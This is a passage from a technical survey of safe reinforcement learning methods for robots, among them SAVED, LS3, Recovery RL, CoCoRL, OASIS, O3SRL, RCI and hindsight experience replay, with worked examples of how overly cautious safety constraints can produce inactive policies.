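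SAVED assumes that the agent always starts in nearly the same place, that the goal is fixed and known, and that the user can supply a test for whether a state violates a constraint. The starting place matters because an agent that began far from every demonstration might have no 15-step plan that reaches the safe set. The demonstrations must also obey the constraints, though they may be slow.

### Poor demonstrations and a surgical knot

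Thananjeyan and colleagues tested SAVED on four navigation tasks in which the agent pushes a point mass toward a goal against drag and random disturbances. The first has no obstacle. The second has a large obstacle in the way, the third adds a narrow channel through it, and in the fourth the obstacle surrounds the goal except for a small opening. The agent received 100 demonstrations for the fourth task and 50 for each of the others. The demonstrations were deliberately poor. They followed an inefficient hand-tuned path for the first half and took 68 to 78 steps on average.

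SAVED never violated a constraint in these tasks, and it succeeded more often than every other reinforcement learner with the same sparse reward. Nair and colleagues' method, soft actor-critic (SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm), and a planner with a learned dynamics model but no value function or safe set all had the same demonstrations. All three mostly obeyed the constraints but completed none of the tasks in the first 100 iterations.

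Slow learning from a sparse reward must explain why SAC and the method of Nair and colleagues failed on the first task, which has no obstacle and therefore no penalty. On the other tasks, the penalty of 100 for a violation probably made matters worse by discouraging action. When Thananjeyan and colleagues varied the penalty on the second task, a high one taught the agent to avoid the obstacle but delayed success, while a low one led to more risks and more successes. Both methods eventually found routes of about 21 steps on that task, within 10,000 iterations.

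Removing the safe-set condition from SAVED lowered its success rate considerably, especially around obstacles, so restricting exploration helped the agent finish. Twenty demonstrations were enough for consistent success on the first two tasks, and ten were sometimes enough on the second. The quality of the demonstrations mattered little. On the first task, the demonstrations averaged 118 steps, and after ten iterations SAVED needed fewer than 30 steps.

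The distance α, which sets how far the safe set extends around each recorded state, mattered more. When α was too small, the agent could barely explore and failed to make progress toward the goal, but when it was too large, the agent entered unsafe regions early in training.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also trained a real surgical robot to tie a knot. One arm learned to wrap the thread around a second arm, which followed a fixed program. The learning arm had to stay within a one-centimeter tube around the demonstrated path, and β was 0.8, so the planner accepted some risk. During training, which took 50 attempts or about an hour, the robot succeeded more than 75 percent of the time and occasionally left the tube. Afterwards, it tied the knot in all 20 trials. The learned part took 21.9 steps on average, compared with about 34 in the 100 demonstrations.

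SAC almost always left the tube and never tied the knot. The planner without a safe set rarely left the tube but almost never finished. The tube also limits what this experiment can show about exploration, because the robot could smooth and speed up the demonstrated motion but not look for a different one.

In another task, the robot had to trace a figure eight. Where the path crosses itself, SAVED took a shortcut to the end, so the researchers had to split the figure into two tasks. A safe set records which states the agent can reach the goal from, but not what it should do on the way.

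### A safe set for camera images

Measuring the distance to every recorded state becomes impractical when the states are camera images. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore compresses each image to 32 numbers and trains a classifier to recognize the safe set, using states from successful episodes as positive examples and all other recorded states as negative ones. A second classifier learns to recognize constraint violations, so LS3 needs recordings of violations as well as successes.

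A failed episode may pass through perfectly good states before it goes wrong. To avoid marking them all as unsafe, Wilcox and colleagues train the safe-set classifier f toward

max( 1[s was part of a success], γ_S · f(s′) )

where s′ is the next state and γ_S is between 0 and 1. A state from a failed episode thus gets partial credit if it led to a state that the classifier considers safe. The planner initially requires a score of 0.8 at the end of a plan. If no plan qualifies, it multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and tries again.

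The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in success, followed by the share with a violation. SAC started from a policy cloned from the successful demonstrations and was penalized for violations.

| Task | SAC | LS3 without the safe set | LS3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate around an obstacle | 0.0% / 0.6% | 81.8% / 1.9% | 98.8% / 0.5% |
| Reach a target with a two-joint arm | 50.2% / 14.6% | 73.6% / 24.7% | 87.0% / 10.2% |
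| Push three blocks | 42.5% / 3.3% | 36.6% / 12.2% | 64.8% / 10.7% |

On the navigation task, SAC was about as safe as LS3 but never reached the goal.

On the pushing task, LS3 had three times as many violations as SAC. Wilcox and colleagues say this is because SAC succeeded less often and so spent less time near dangerous states. That can explain only part of the difference, because LS3 also had about twice as many violations per success.

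### When the safe set shrinks

With too few demonstrations, this approach can produce the inaction it is meant to prevent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) used the LS3 procedure to train agents on three navigation tasks with different numbers of demonstrations. In the first task, the agent steers around a block by setting its velocity. It never earned any reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In the second, the agent travels through a pipe between two chambers, and it needed at least 50 demonstrations to earn any reward. In the third, the agent controls its acceleration instead of its velocity, and no number of demonstrations produced a reliable policy. A single image does not show how fast this agent is moving, so the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent can still stop.

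Quessy and colleagues traced the failures to a feedback loop. An agent trained on few demonstrations often misses the goal. Its failed episodes enter the training data, which shrinks the safe set and the value function. The agent then explores less and adds more failures to the data. After 50 updates on the first task, the safe set had almost disappeared, and the agent stayed at its start.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each of 25 successful demonstrations spends four steps near the start, giving the classifier 100 positive examples there. One episode in which the agent stands still for 100 steps adds 100 negative examples, so the share of positive examples falls to 50 percent. With partial credit at the γ_S of 0.3 that Quessy and colleagues used, the classifier's score settles at about 0.59, below the initial threshold of 0.8. With 125 demonstrations, the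 score would be 0.88 after one motionless episode and 0.78 after two. Inactivity is especially damaging because it adds failures near the start, where every attempt must pass.

Lowering the threshold, as LS3 does, can make some plans admissible again, but it does not correct the value function. If the value function predicts failure from every state, moving has no advantage over staying, and the 15-step advantage in the earlier SAVED example disappears.

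SAVED is less exposed to this loop because failed episodes never remove states from its safe set. It also worked with 20 demonstrations on two tasks. But it received exact positions and velocities instead of images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the negative examples. The minimum of 125 is also not fixed for LS3. Wilcox and colleagues' agent learned a very similar navigation task from 50 successful recordings and 50 violations.

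Besides more data, more varied data may help. Quessy and colleagues compared three sets of 200 recordings for the first task, each split evenly between successes and violations. One set came entirely from hand-written controllers, and another entirely from a learner trained to develop several distinct behaviors. The agent trained on the controllers' data reached the goal sooner, but after 50 episodes of its own practice, the agent trained on the varied data had a larger safe set. Generating the varied data took four million training steps, during which only a penalty discouraged collisions, so this approach makes most sense in a simulator.

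### Forgetting failures

Quessy and colleagues' own remedy is optimistic forgetting. After every 25 episodes, the learner checks its average return on a scale from 0 to 1. If it is below 0.5, the learner deletes all 25 episodes from its training data. The demonstrations remain, so a run of failures can no longer outweigh them.

With this change, the agent learned the first task from 25 demonstrations instead of 125. It also learned to reach the goal in the third task, with 125 demonstrations. The safe set on the first task now grew during training. The data contained the same demonstrations and the same kinds of failures as before, so the earlier inaction came from how the learner used its failures, not from a lack of safe routes.

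Deleting failures could make the agent less safe, because a failed episode may contain its only record of a hazard. Suppose the demonstrations of violations all show collisions with the front of a block, but the agent keeps hitting the back. If this happens often enough to bring the average return below 0.5, the learner deletes those collisions, and the violation classifier loses its examples of the back of the block. The networks may retain some of what they learned from those examples for a while, but further training no longer reinforces it. The agent may then have to hit the back of the block again to relearn that doing so is a violation.

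Forgetting also makes the remaining data too favorable. Suppose a route works half the time, and use the success rate in place of the return. The learner keeps each group of 25 episodes in which at least 13 succeed and deletes the rest. The groups it keeps have an average success rate of 58 percent, so the learner would overestimate the route even with unlimited practice.

Quessy and colleagues report returns but no violation rates, so we don't know how much safety is lost. One possible compromise would be to delete failures only from the data for the safe set and the value function, and keep them for the dynamics model and the violation classifier. The agent's estimates of whether it can reach the goal would stay optimistic, and it would still learn from past collisions.

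### Learning from recorded violations

A learner can also start from recordings of violations, which need not show anyone completing the task. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) made such recordings for their navigation tasks by placing the agent in various spots and steering it into the nearest obstacle.

From the recordings, the method trains a safety critic, which estimates the discounted probability that the agent will violate a constraint in the future:

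Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. Two policies share control. The task policy learns only from the task reward and proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for that action exceeds a limit ε_risk, a separate recovery policy instead chooses an action that lowers the risk.

Because the task policy receives no penalty, accidents do not directly lower its estimate of an attempt's value. It must still learn that the recovery policy replaces some of its proposed actions, so the method stores each transition as if the proposed action had caused the result. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested removing this step on one task, lifting a block without toppling its neighbors, and the agent rarely completed it. Because the two policies are separate, designers can combine the recovery policy with other learning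 algorithms, including ones that relabel failed attempts.

In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, and on a real surgical robot it was three times as high. The researchers add 1 to both counts before dividing, so an agent that never moves gets a ratio of 1, which is higher than the ratio for an agent with 100 successes and 200 violations. Because the ratio can favor inaction, the success counts also matter. Recovery RL matched or exceeded the next best method's successes on every simulated task except the one with a moving obstacle.

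The method also worked well on the block-lifting task with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of the 20,000 used in the main experiment. Skipping the initial training on violations hurt performance much more than freezing the critic and recovery policy afterwards.

Learning which states are unsafe does not show an agent where the goal is. When Wilcox and colleagues added Recovery RL to SAC on their navigation task, the violation rate fell from 0.6 to 0.1 percent, but the success rate remained zero. In their own Recovery RL experiments, Thananjeyan and colleagues used task demonstrations to initialize the task policy where exploration was difficult. They also found that if γ_risk is too high, the estimated risk spreads so widely that the critic can hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. The recovery policy would then interrupt harmless actions too.

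*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) presents CERES, a method that learns from both positive and negative examples. An action is a positive example if the agent can still avoid failure after taking it, and a negative example otherwise. A network learns limits on the action in each state from these examples. If the policy proposes an action outside the limits, CERES replaces it with the closest permitted one.

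Pham and colleagues recorded 500 trajectories of a person steering through a maze with a computer mouse. They generated most of the negative examples by trying nearby actions and noting which ones ended in failure. They also labeled every reversal of the person's path as negative. Backing up isn't necessarily unsafe, so the resulting limits partly encode progress toward the goal.

CERES can also find its own examples. A second policy starts from a state whose safety is uncertain and tries to survive for a set number of steps. The action that led to that state is labeled positive if the policy succeeds and negative if it fails repeatedly. This requires a way to restore the environment to earlier states. The network also keeps a minimum range of actions open, so its limits cannot leave the agent with no room to act, as LS3's safe set can. In a state with no safe action, though, that range would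 have to include unsafe ones.

### Inferring constraints from safe behavior alone

Sometimes the only recordings available show people behaving safely. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer constraints from such recordings with a method called CoCoRL, which does not require the demonstrators' rewards. The demonstrators may have different goals, such as turning left or right at an intersection, as long as they all obey the same constraints.

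CoCoRL describes each policy π by a list of numbers f(π), the expected discounted totals of features such as speed or closeness to other cars. It assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features. If two policies are within a cost limit, then so is any policy whose totals are a weighted average of theirs. The method therefore accepts every policy of the form

f(π) = w₁f(π₁) + w₂f(π₂) + … + w_k f(π_k)

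where π₁ to π_k are the demonstrators' policies and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. This is the convex hull of the demonstrations. It is a safe set of policies instead of states, and every policy in it satisfies the true constraints if the totals are exact.

Under the same formula, unvisited states can end up forbidden. Suppose one feature is the time spent in a particular grid cell, and no demonstrator ever enters that cell. The feature's total is zero for every demonstrator, so every weighted average is also zero, and any policy that enters the cell, even briefly, lies outside the hull. The demonstrators may have avoided the cell because it was dangerous or merely because it was out of their way, and we can't tell which from the recordings.

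Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the safety of a policy outside the hull, because for every such policy, some constraints fit all the demonstrations but make the policy unsafe. The hull can even exclude behavior more careful than any demonstration. If the demonstrators' totals for closeness to other cars range from 2 to 6, totals of 0 and 8 are both outside the hull, because the method has no information about whether low or high totals are dangerous.

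How much this matters depends on the features. With one feature per cell, a new route is forbidden by default. With features such as speed and distance to other cars, the agent may drive somewhere new if its feature totals resemble those of the demonstrators. In a driving simulation, CoCoRL learned constraints from demonstrations of left and right turns, and an agent using those constraints drove straight through the intersection safely.

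CoCoRL also needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well in the simulation. With fewer, its search sometimes found no acceptable policy, and the program used a default controller that stops before the intersection and earns no reward. In the original environment, this inaction was unnecessary because the demonstrators' policies are always in the hull. A comparison program that reused the best demonstrated policy earned more reward there than CoCoRL. Lindner and colleagues suspect that their optimizer relied too heavily on random exploration to find a first acceptable policy, so it could miss a small safe set even when that set contained a good driving policy.

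In unfamiliar territory, a method trained on recorded violations may allow a dangerous action because no one has recorded its danger, while CoCoRL, which learns from safe demonstrations, may forbid a harmless action because no one has demonstrated it. For a surgical robot, the first error could do enough harm to justify accepting the second. But if the agent needs to cross an undemonstrated region to finish its task, practicing inside the hull won't show whether that region is safe, so the agent needs another demonstration or permission to take a risk.

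## Learning from recorded data without exploring

Offline safe reinforcement learning computes a policy from recorded data alone, which usually include the reward and safety cost of every step. Because the learner doesn't explore, it has no accidents during training. It also keeps training on the same recorded successes however cautious its current policy is, which avoids the feedback loop in which an inactive agent stops collecting useful data. But if it misjudges an action that is missing from the data, it has no way to discover the error.

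### Why the policy must stay near the data

In the state after a recorded step, the policy may choose an action that is missing from the data. The critic can only guess that action's value, which is the problem that DQfD's margin loss addresses for demonstrations. Suppose twenty unrecorded actions all have a true value of 0, and the critic's guesses have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest guess will be about 0.9 on average, and the policy will pick that action. An online agent would try it, receive no reward and lower the estimate. Offline, this extrapolation error remains and spreads to earlier states. The policy also drifts toward actions whose cost the critic underestimates. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recounts that DDPG failed to learn a good policy from fixed data even when a single policy had collected all of it.

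The usual remedy is to keep the learned policy π close to the behavior policy π_B, the policy or mixture of policies that produced the data. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, state the problem as:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d and D(π, π_B) ≤ ε

D measures how much the two policies differ in their choice of actions, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, turn both conditions into penalties. In the notation used here, the learner looks for the policy that maximizes

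J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) − w·D(π, π_B)

The return and the λ term are the same as in online training. The w term, or regularizer, penalizes departures from the recorded behavior with a constant weight. Designers can build the regularizer into the critic instead of the policy, as in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization* (2021).

The regularizer does not account for the quality of the recorded behavior. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names this as the main limitation of the approach, which relies on data from an expert or a nearly optimal policy.

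### Conservative and tempting data

Yao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unsuitable data. Let π* be the optimal policy, the one with the highest return among policies that stay within the cost limit.

- A policy π is tempting if J_R(π) > J_R(π*).
- A policy π is conservative if J_R(π) < J_R(π*) and J_C(π) < J_C(π*).

A dataset takes the label of the policy that collected it, tempting or conservative. The definition of tempting does not include cost, but every tempting policy exceeds the cost limit, because π* earns the most reward of any policy within the limit. A policy that earns less than π* at a higher cost is neither. Because π* changes with the limit, data that are tempting at a limit of 5 may be conservative at a limit of 40.

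A small example shows what the regularizer does with each kind. A delivery robot drives at speed x, earns a reward of x and incurs a cost of x²/5. With a cost limit of 5, the best speed is 5, and the multiplier that makes it optimal is 0.5. Now add a regularizer 0.4(x − b)², where b is the speed in the data. The learned speed becomes 1 + 0.8b:

| Data | Recorded speed | Learned speed | Reward | Cost (limit 5) |
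|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Optimal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tempting | 9 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 13.4 |

The multiplier was fixed at 0.5 here. If it can adjust, it rises to 2.1 on the tempting data and brings the speed down to 5. On the conservative data it falls to 0, its minimum, and the robot still drives at only 2.25. An adjustable multiplier can therefore correct a violation but cannot restore the lost reward, because the pull toward slow driving remains even without the cost penalty.

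Even the correction on tempting data is doubtful in practice, because it requires an accurate estimate of the cost at speed 5 when all the recordings show speeds near 9. With a hard limit on the distance, such as |x − b| ≤ 1, the slowest speed allowed is 8, so the correction is impossible.

### What the bound covers

Yao and colleagues also bound the difference in expected cost between a learned policy and the optimal one:

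|J_C(π) − J_C(π*)| ≤ (2C_max / (1 − γ)) · [ D_TV(d_data, d*) + E D_TV(π, π*) ]

C_max is the largest cost of a single step. D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The first distance compares how often each state occurs in the data and under the optimal policy. The second compares the actions of the learned and optimal policies, averaged over the states the optimal policy visits. The cost gap therefore cannot be large if states occur about as often in the data as under the optimal policy and the learned policy acts almost optimally in the states the optimal policy visits.

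With C_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the sum of the distances by 200, so a sum of 0.05 allows a gap of 10. At a sum of 0.5, the bound reaches 100, the highest discounted cost any policy can have, so it no longer excludes anything. The proof also assumes that the learned policy's states lie between those in the data and those of the optimal policy. A policy that reaches states found in neither would break this assumption.

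The bound covers only cost. If a robot stands still and incurs no cost, its cost gap is at most the limit, however much reward it gives up. A similar argument with the largest reward in place of C_max would bound the reward gap, but Yao and colleagues do not make that argument. Their later guarantee for OASIS bounds only how far the cost can exceed the limit, so a motionless robot that incurs no cost satisfies that guarantee too.

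### Reweighting and generating data

Sampling the better trajectories more often is a simple way to improve unsuitable data. If 10 of 1,000 trajectories are both safe and rewarding, giving each 99 times the weight of the others makes them half of the training samples. Yao and colleagues tested a version that computes the weights from each trajectory's reward and cost. It worked when the data covered the full range of behavior but not on tempting data, which lacked the necessary trajectories.

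The regularized objective has the same limitation. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *FAWAC*, derive the best policy under a closeness constraint and find that it is a reweighted version of the behavior policy:

π(a|s) ∝ π_B(a|s) · exp( (A_R(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / τ )

A_R and A_C are an action's advantages, meaning how much more reward and cost it brings than the current policy's average. The multiplier ν weighs cost against reward, and τ controls how strongly the advantages count. An action that π_B never takes keeps a probability of zero, and rare actions remain rare. Suppose the recorded robot moved in 1 percent of cases and stood still in the rest, the combined advantage of moving over standing still is 1, and τ = 0.5. The learned policy then moves only 7 percent of the time, even though moving is correctly estimated to be better.

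A learner also can't always make up for missing examples of moderate behavior by mixing extremes. In the delivery example, suppose half the recordings show a speed of 1 and half a speed of 9. The best mixture within the cost limit uses the fast recordings 30 percent of the time and earns 3.4 on average, while driving steadily at the right speed earns 5.

OASIS instead generates new trajectories with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into data in small steps. The model trains on short pieces of the recorded trajectories, each labeled with its total reward and cost. It sometimes trains without the labels, so it learns both what trajectories look like in general and how they vary with reward and cost.

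To generate data for a chosen cost limit, OASIS uses its model to produce a sequence of states from a recorded starting state, a target reward, and a target cost no higher than the limit. At each generation step, it amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without these targets, which strengthens their effect. A second network infers the action that leads from each state to the next, and two more estimate the rewards and costs. An ordinary offline safe learner then trains on the generated data. The new sequences can combine parts of several mediocre trajectories, but errors in any of these networks can produce impossible movements or mark unsafe ones as safe.

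*GAS* argues that generative methods in this field cannot join good transitions from poor trajectories. This criticism concerns models that directly choose actions for a target reward and cost. It applies less to OASIS, because the learner that trains on the generated data uses Q-values, which can combine good steps from different trajectories.

### Results on the two kinds of data

Yao and colleagues tested OASIS on simulated balls, cars and drones. In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for moving fast and incurs cost for speeding or crossing a boundary. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe area. The "tempting" datasets contained few safe trajectories. The cost limit was 20.

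The table gives reward, then cost as a multiple of the limit, both averaged over three training runs. BCQ-Lag combines a Lagrange multiplier with a constraint that keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior. OASIS generates new data and then trains on it with BCQ-Lag, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the new data. FISOR is designed to avoid all violations.

| Task | BCQ-Lag, original data | FISOR | OASIS |
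|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.44 / 2.52 | 0.13 / 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0.49 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

BCQ-Lag exceeded the cost limit on all six tasks despite its multiplier, as we would expect from the robot example for a policy that can only choose actions like those in the data. OASIS kept its average cost within the limit on all six. It gave up little reward on two of the Circle tasks and about a third on the other, but it earned only 0.13 in DroneRun. No other method met the limit in DroneRun, so the experiment doesn't show whether a safe policy could earn more there.

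There is less evidence on conservative data. Yao and colleagues tested agents on BallCircle and CarCircle with several kinds of data and several limits. They report that OASIS earned the highest reward among the safe agents, but they present the results as charts without exact figures. A generator trained on conservative trajectories has to extrapolate to produce rewarding ones, and success on two simple tasks does not show that it could do this when the missing behavior is more complex.

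If the recorded data contain no violations, the cost critic is trained only on zeros and has no basis for predicting a higher cost anywhere. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) therefore gives the learner a description of the constraint along with the data.

### Inaction without exploration

Offline learners can still become inactive. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training the policy and the multiplier λ together is unstable offline and can produce policies with almost no reward. An online learner can run its current policy and count the costs before changing λ, but an offline learner has to estimate them from other policies' trajectories, and errors in the estimate directly affect the penalty.

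Their method, O3SRL, avoids this estimate by choosing λ from five values between 0 and 5. A bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options to pick, selects one. The offline learner TD3+BC, which includes a cloning loss, then takes ten training steps with the reward

r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d)

The amount (1 − γ)d is the cost limit spread over time. A large λ lowers returns when the policy's costs exceed this amount and raises them when costs stay below it. The bandit moves probability toward values of λ that give low returns, so it favors large penalties when costs are too high and small ones otherwise. "Online" in the paper's title refers to this repeated adjustment, but the agent never acts during training. The cap of 5 also prevents the penalty from growing without limit.

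Chemingui and colleagues used a stricter cost limit of 5 and added four-legged "ant" robots. They compared O3SRL with, among others, behavior cloning on only the safe trajectories and CPQ, a method that treats actions outside the data as unsafe. The table again shows reward and cost, with 1 as the limit:

| Task | Cloning safe data | CPQ | O3SRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.16 / 4.50 | 0.09 / 2.20 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
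| CarRun | 0.92 / 0.26 | 0.93 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.41 / 1.62 | 0.29 / 2.35 | 0.32 / 0.68 |
| AntRun | 0.56 / 1.15 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.33 / 0.14 |
| BallCircle | 0.45 / 1.21 | 0.56 / 1.11 | 0.62 / 0.06 |
| CarCircle | 0.31 / 1.57 | 0.71 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | 0.50 / 1.22 | −0.21 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.23 |
| AntCircle | 0.40 / 4.72 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.00 |

On AntCircle, CPQ earned no reward and incurred no safety cost. O3SRL earned a reward of 0.48 from the same data, also with no safety cost, so CPQ missed a policy that was both safe and useful. On AntRun, two other methods also stayed safe but earned rewards of only 0.02 and 0.03. These results look like inaction caused by safety penalties, although Chemingui and colleagues do not describe the robots' movements.

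O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on all eight tasks. But in DroneRun, the standard deviation over its three runs was 1.18 times the limit, so at least one run must have exceeded it. O3SRL had the highest reward among safe methods on only two tasks. Cloning safe trajectories exceeded the limit on seven tasks, perhaps because small imitation errors led the robot into states that those trajectories don't cover.

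Keswani and colleagues use no multiplier. Their method, FOCAL, estimates whether any policy could remain safe from each recorded state onward. If one could, FOCAL trains its policy to increase reward. Otherwise, it trains the policy to reduce future violations. In both cases, it also trains the policy to stay near the recorded action. They leave the safety term out in safe states because it could keep the policy farther from danger than necessary and lower its reward. FOCAL met the cost limits on every task they evaluated in DSRL, the standard collection of datasets for this problem, and its rewards were competitive with or higher than those of earlier methods. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also chooses actions without a multiplier. It uses critics to discard proposed actions whose predicted cost is too high and to select the most rewarding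 of the rest. It outperformed strong earlier methods across 38 DSRL tasks.

### Learning from the moment someone pressed stop

All these methods need a cost for every recorded step, or enough information to calculate one. Often the only record is that a supervisor stopped an attempt. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) assigns a total cost of 1 to each stopped attempt and 0 to every other attempt. Its method, RCI, then infers which earlier steps led to the stop.

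A network reads the trajectory step by step and predicts its final cost. The cost of each step is the change in that prediction, plus a correction at the last step that makes the total exact:

c̃_t = Ĉ_t − Ĉ_{t−1} + δ_t

Suppose the predictions before a stop are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The step costs are then 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the correction adds 0.1 to the last cost, bringing the total to 1. The third step has the largest cost because it made a stop much more likely. In a trajectory without a stop, the positive and negative changes cancel out.

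Gelo and colleagues prove that the new costs leave the set of permitted policies and the best policy unchanged, even if the predictions are poor, because each trajectory's total cost stays the same. This holds exactly only for undiscounted sums. With discounting, moving a cost to an earlier step increases its contribution to the total, by a factor of 1.65 for 50 steps at γ = 0.99, so the equivalence is only approximate.

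The experiments tested RCI on highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a hazardous region. The data for each task were 5,000 episodes recorded from policies trained to ignore safety. An automatic supervisor cut each episode at the first violation, which on the highway meant coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle. BCQ-Lag was then trained on the inferred costs. RCI had roughly one-fifth as many violations as the comparison methods. On the highway, its return did not differ significantly from that of a learner that ignored safety (p = 0.35), but with few training runs, the test could easily miss a moderate drop in return.

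Gelo and colleagues trained policies with five cost limits, ran each for 1,000 episodes and reported the one with the fewest violations, so the choice of policy was not fully offline. Someone who cannot test policies safely would have to choose the limit another way, and the choice matters. With the strictest limit, the car left the highway altogether and the arm put avoiding the hazard ahead of reaching its target. With a moderate limit, the car kept driving and stayed at a safe distance. Gelo and colleagues also warn that data with too many unsafe trajectories may produce overly cautious policies.

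### If the supervisor is nervous

RCI has no separate measure of danger, so a needless stop made out of nervousness would be labeled with the same cost of 1 as a stop just before a crash. The correction term then preserves this error exactly, and the network spreads it over the earlier steps.

Suppose 10 of 100 recorded drives are truly unsafe, and a nervous supervisor stops those and 20 harmless ones. The average cost in the data is then 0.30 instead of 0.10. If the limit is 0.15, the recorded driving is safe enough, but the measured cost is twice the limit, so the learner raises the multiplier. If the supervisor tends to stop the car when it overtakes, the learned policy may avoid overtaking. The recordings can't correct this, because each stopped drive ends before it can show the car passing safely.

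Gelo and colleagues tested RCI with faulty labels, but the faults were milder than those of a nervous supervisor. In one test, they moved the stops in unsafe trajectories by up to 15 steps in either direction. In another, they reversed the labels of 20 percent of all trajectories and placed the false stops at random steps. RCI's violation rate changed less than those of the comparison methods that used stop labels. But the network would learn to predict a nervous supervisor's mistakes, because they recur in the same situations, unlike the random false stops.

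An agent whose only goal is to avoid emergency stops can learn inaction, even when the stops are justified. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied agents that practice under supervision and receive −1 for each emergency stop, with no task reward. In one task, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

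To prevent inaction, Pronovost and colleagues' RIFT adds a penalty for departing from an earlier policy that had already partly learned the task. With this penalty, the lander landed. Staying close to earlier behavior causes inaction when that behavior is overly cautious, but here it prevented inaction. RCI's recordings include the task reward, which also guards against inaction, but a high enough multiplier can outweigh that reward.

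If the lander's supervisor stopped every approach to the ground, however gentle, hovering would be the best way to avoid stops. Keeping the new policy close to the earlier one could then preserve landing only by accepting some stops. A better precaution is to record stops separately from costs and replay a sample of the stopped approaches in a simulator that lets them continue. If most of those landings are safe, the designer can remove the false labels before training.

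## Relabeling failed attempts as successes at other goals

Most of the remedies so far depend on recordings from a person, a controller or an earlier policy. Hindsight goal relabeling instead uses the learner's own failed attempts, changing the goal afterwards so that they count as successes. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard version, usually shortened to HER. It gives the learner a success to train on after almost every episode, provided that the learner moves.

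### Policies that take a goal as input

A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) receives a goal g along with the state s, so a single network can learn to push a box to any point on a table. The critic also takes the goal as an input and estimates Q(s, a, g).

HER needs two more functions. The test f_g(s) equals 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 otherwise. The map m assigns to each state a goal that this state satisfies. For the box-pushing robot, the state includes the angles and velocities of all its joints, but m(s) is only the position of the box, and f_g(s) is 1 if the box lies close enough to g. The reward is

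r(s, a, g) = −[f_g(s′) = 0]

which is −1 if the next state s′ misses the goal and 0 if it satisfies it.

After each episode, HER stores every transition with the goal the agent was pursuing, then stores it again with other goals and recomputed rewards. The "final" strategy uses the goal m(s_T) that the last state of the episode satisfies. For each transition, the "future" strategy draws k states that the agent reached later in the same episode and uses the goals they satisfy. With k = 4, four out of five stored transitions are relabeled.

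### A five-step failure, relabeled

Suppose a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor and has five steps to reach cell 6. It moves right twice, left once and right twice more, and ends in cell 3. The table shows the rewards for the original goal, for the "final" goal and for one possible draw of "future" goals with k = 1:

| Step | Move | Reward, goal 6 | Reward, final goal 3 | Future goal and reward |
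|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 | −1 | −1 | goal 2: −1 |
| 2 | 1 → 2 | −1 | −1 | goal 2: 0 |
| 3 | 2 → 1 | −1 | −1 | goal 1: 0 |
| 4 | 1 → 2 | −1 | −1 | goal 3: −1 |
| 5 | 2 → 3 | −1 | 0 | goal 3: 0 |

Every step has the same reward under the original goal, so the learner can't tell from the data which moves were better until the goal is changed to cell 3. If we ignore discounting and count only recorded moves, going right from cell 2 is then worth 0 and going left is worth −2, because after going left the robot needs two more steps to reach cell 3. The learner can therefore learn a three-step route from a five-step trajectory.

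The robot chose these moves while heading for cell 6, but a step to the right from cell 2 leads to cell 3 whatever the goal. An off-policy learner can therefore train on the recorded step with the reward for the new goal. An on-policy learner cannot do this, because it estimates the quality of its behavior from samples of that behavior, and a trajectory aimed at cell 6 is not a fair sample of how the robot behaves when it aims for cell 3.

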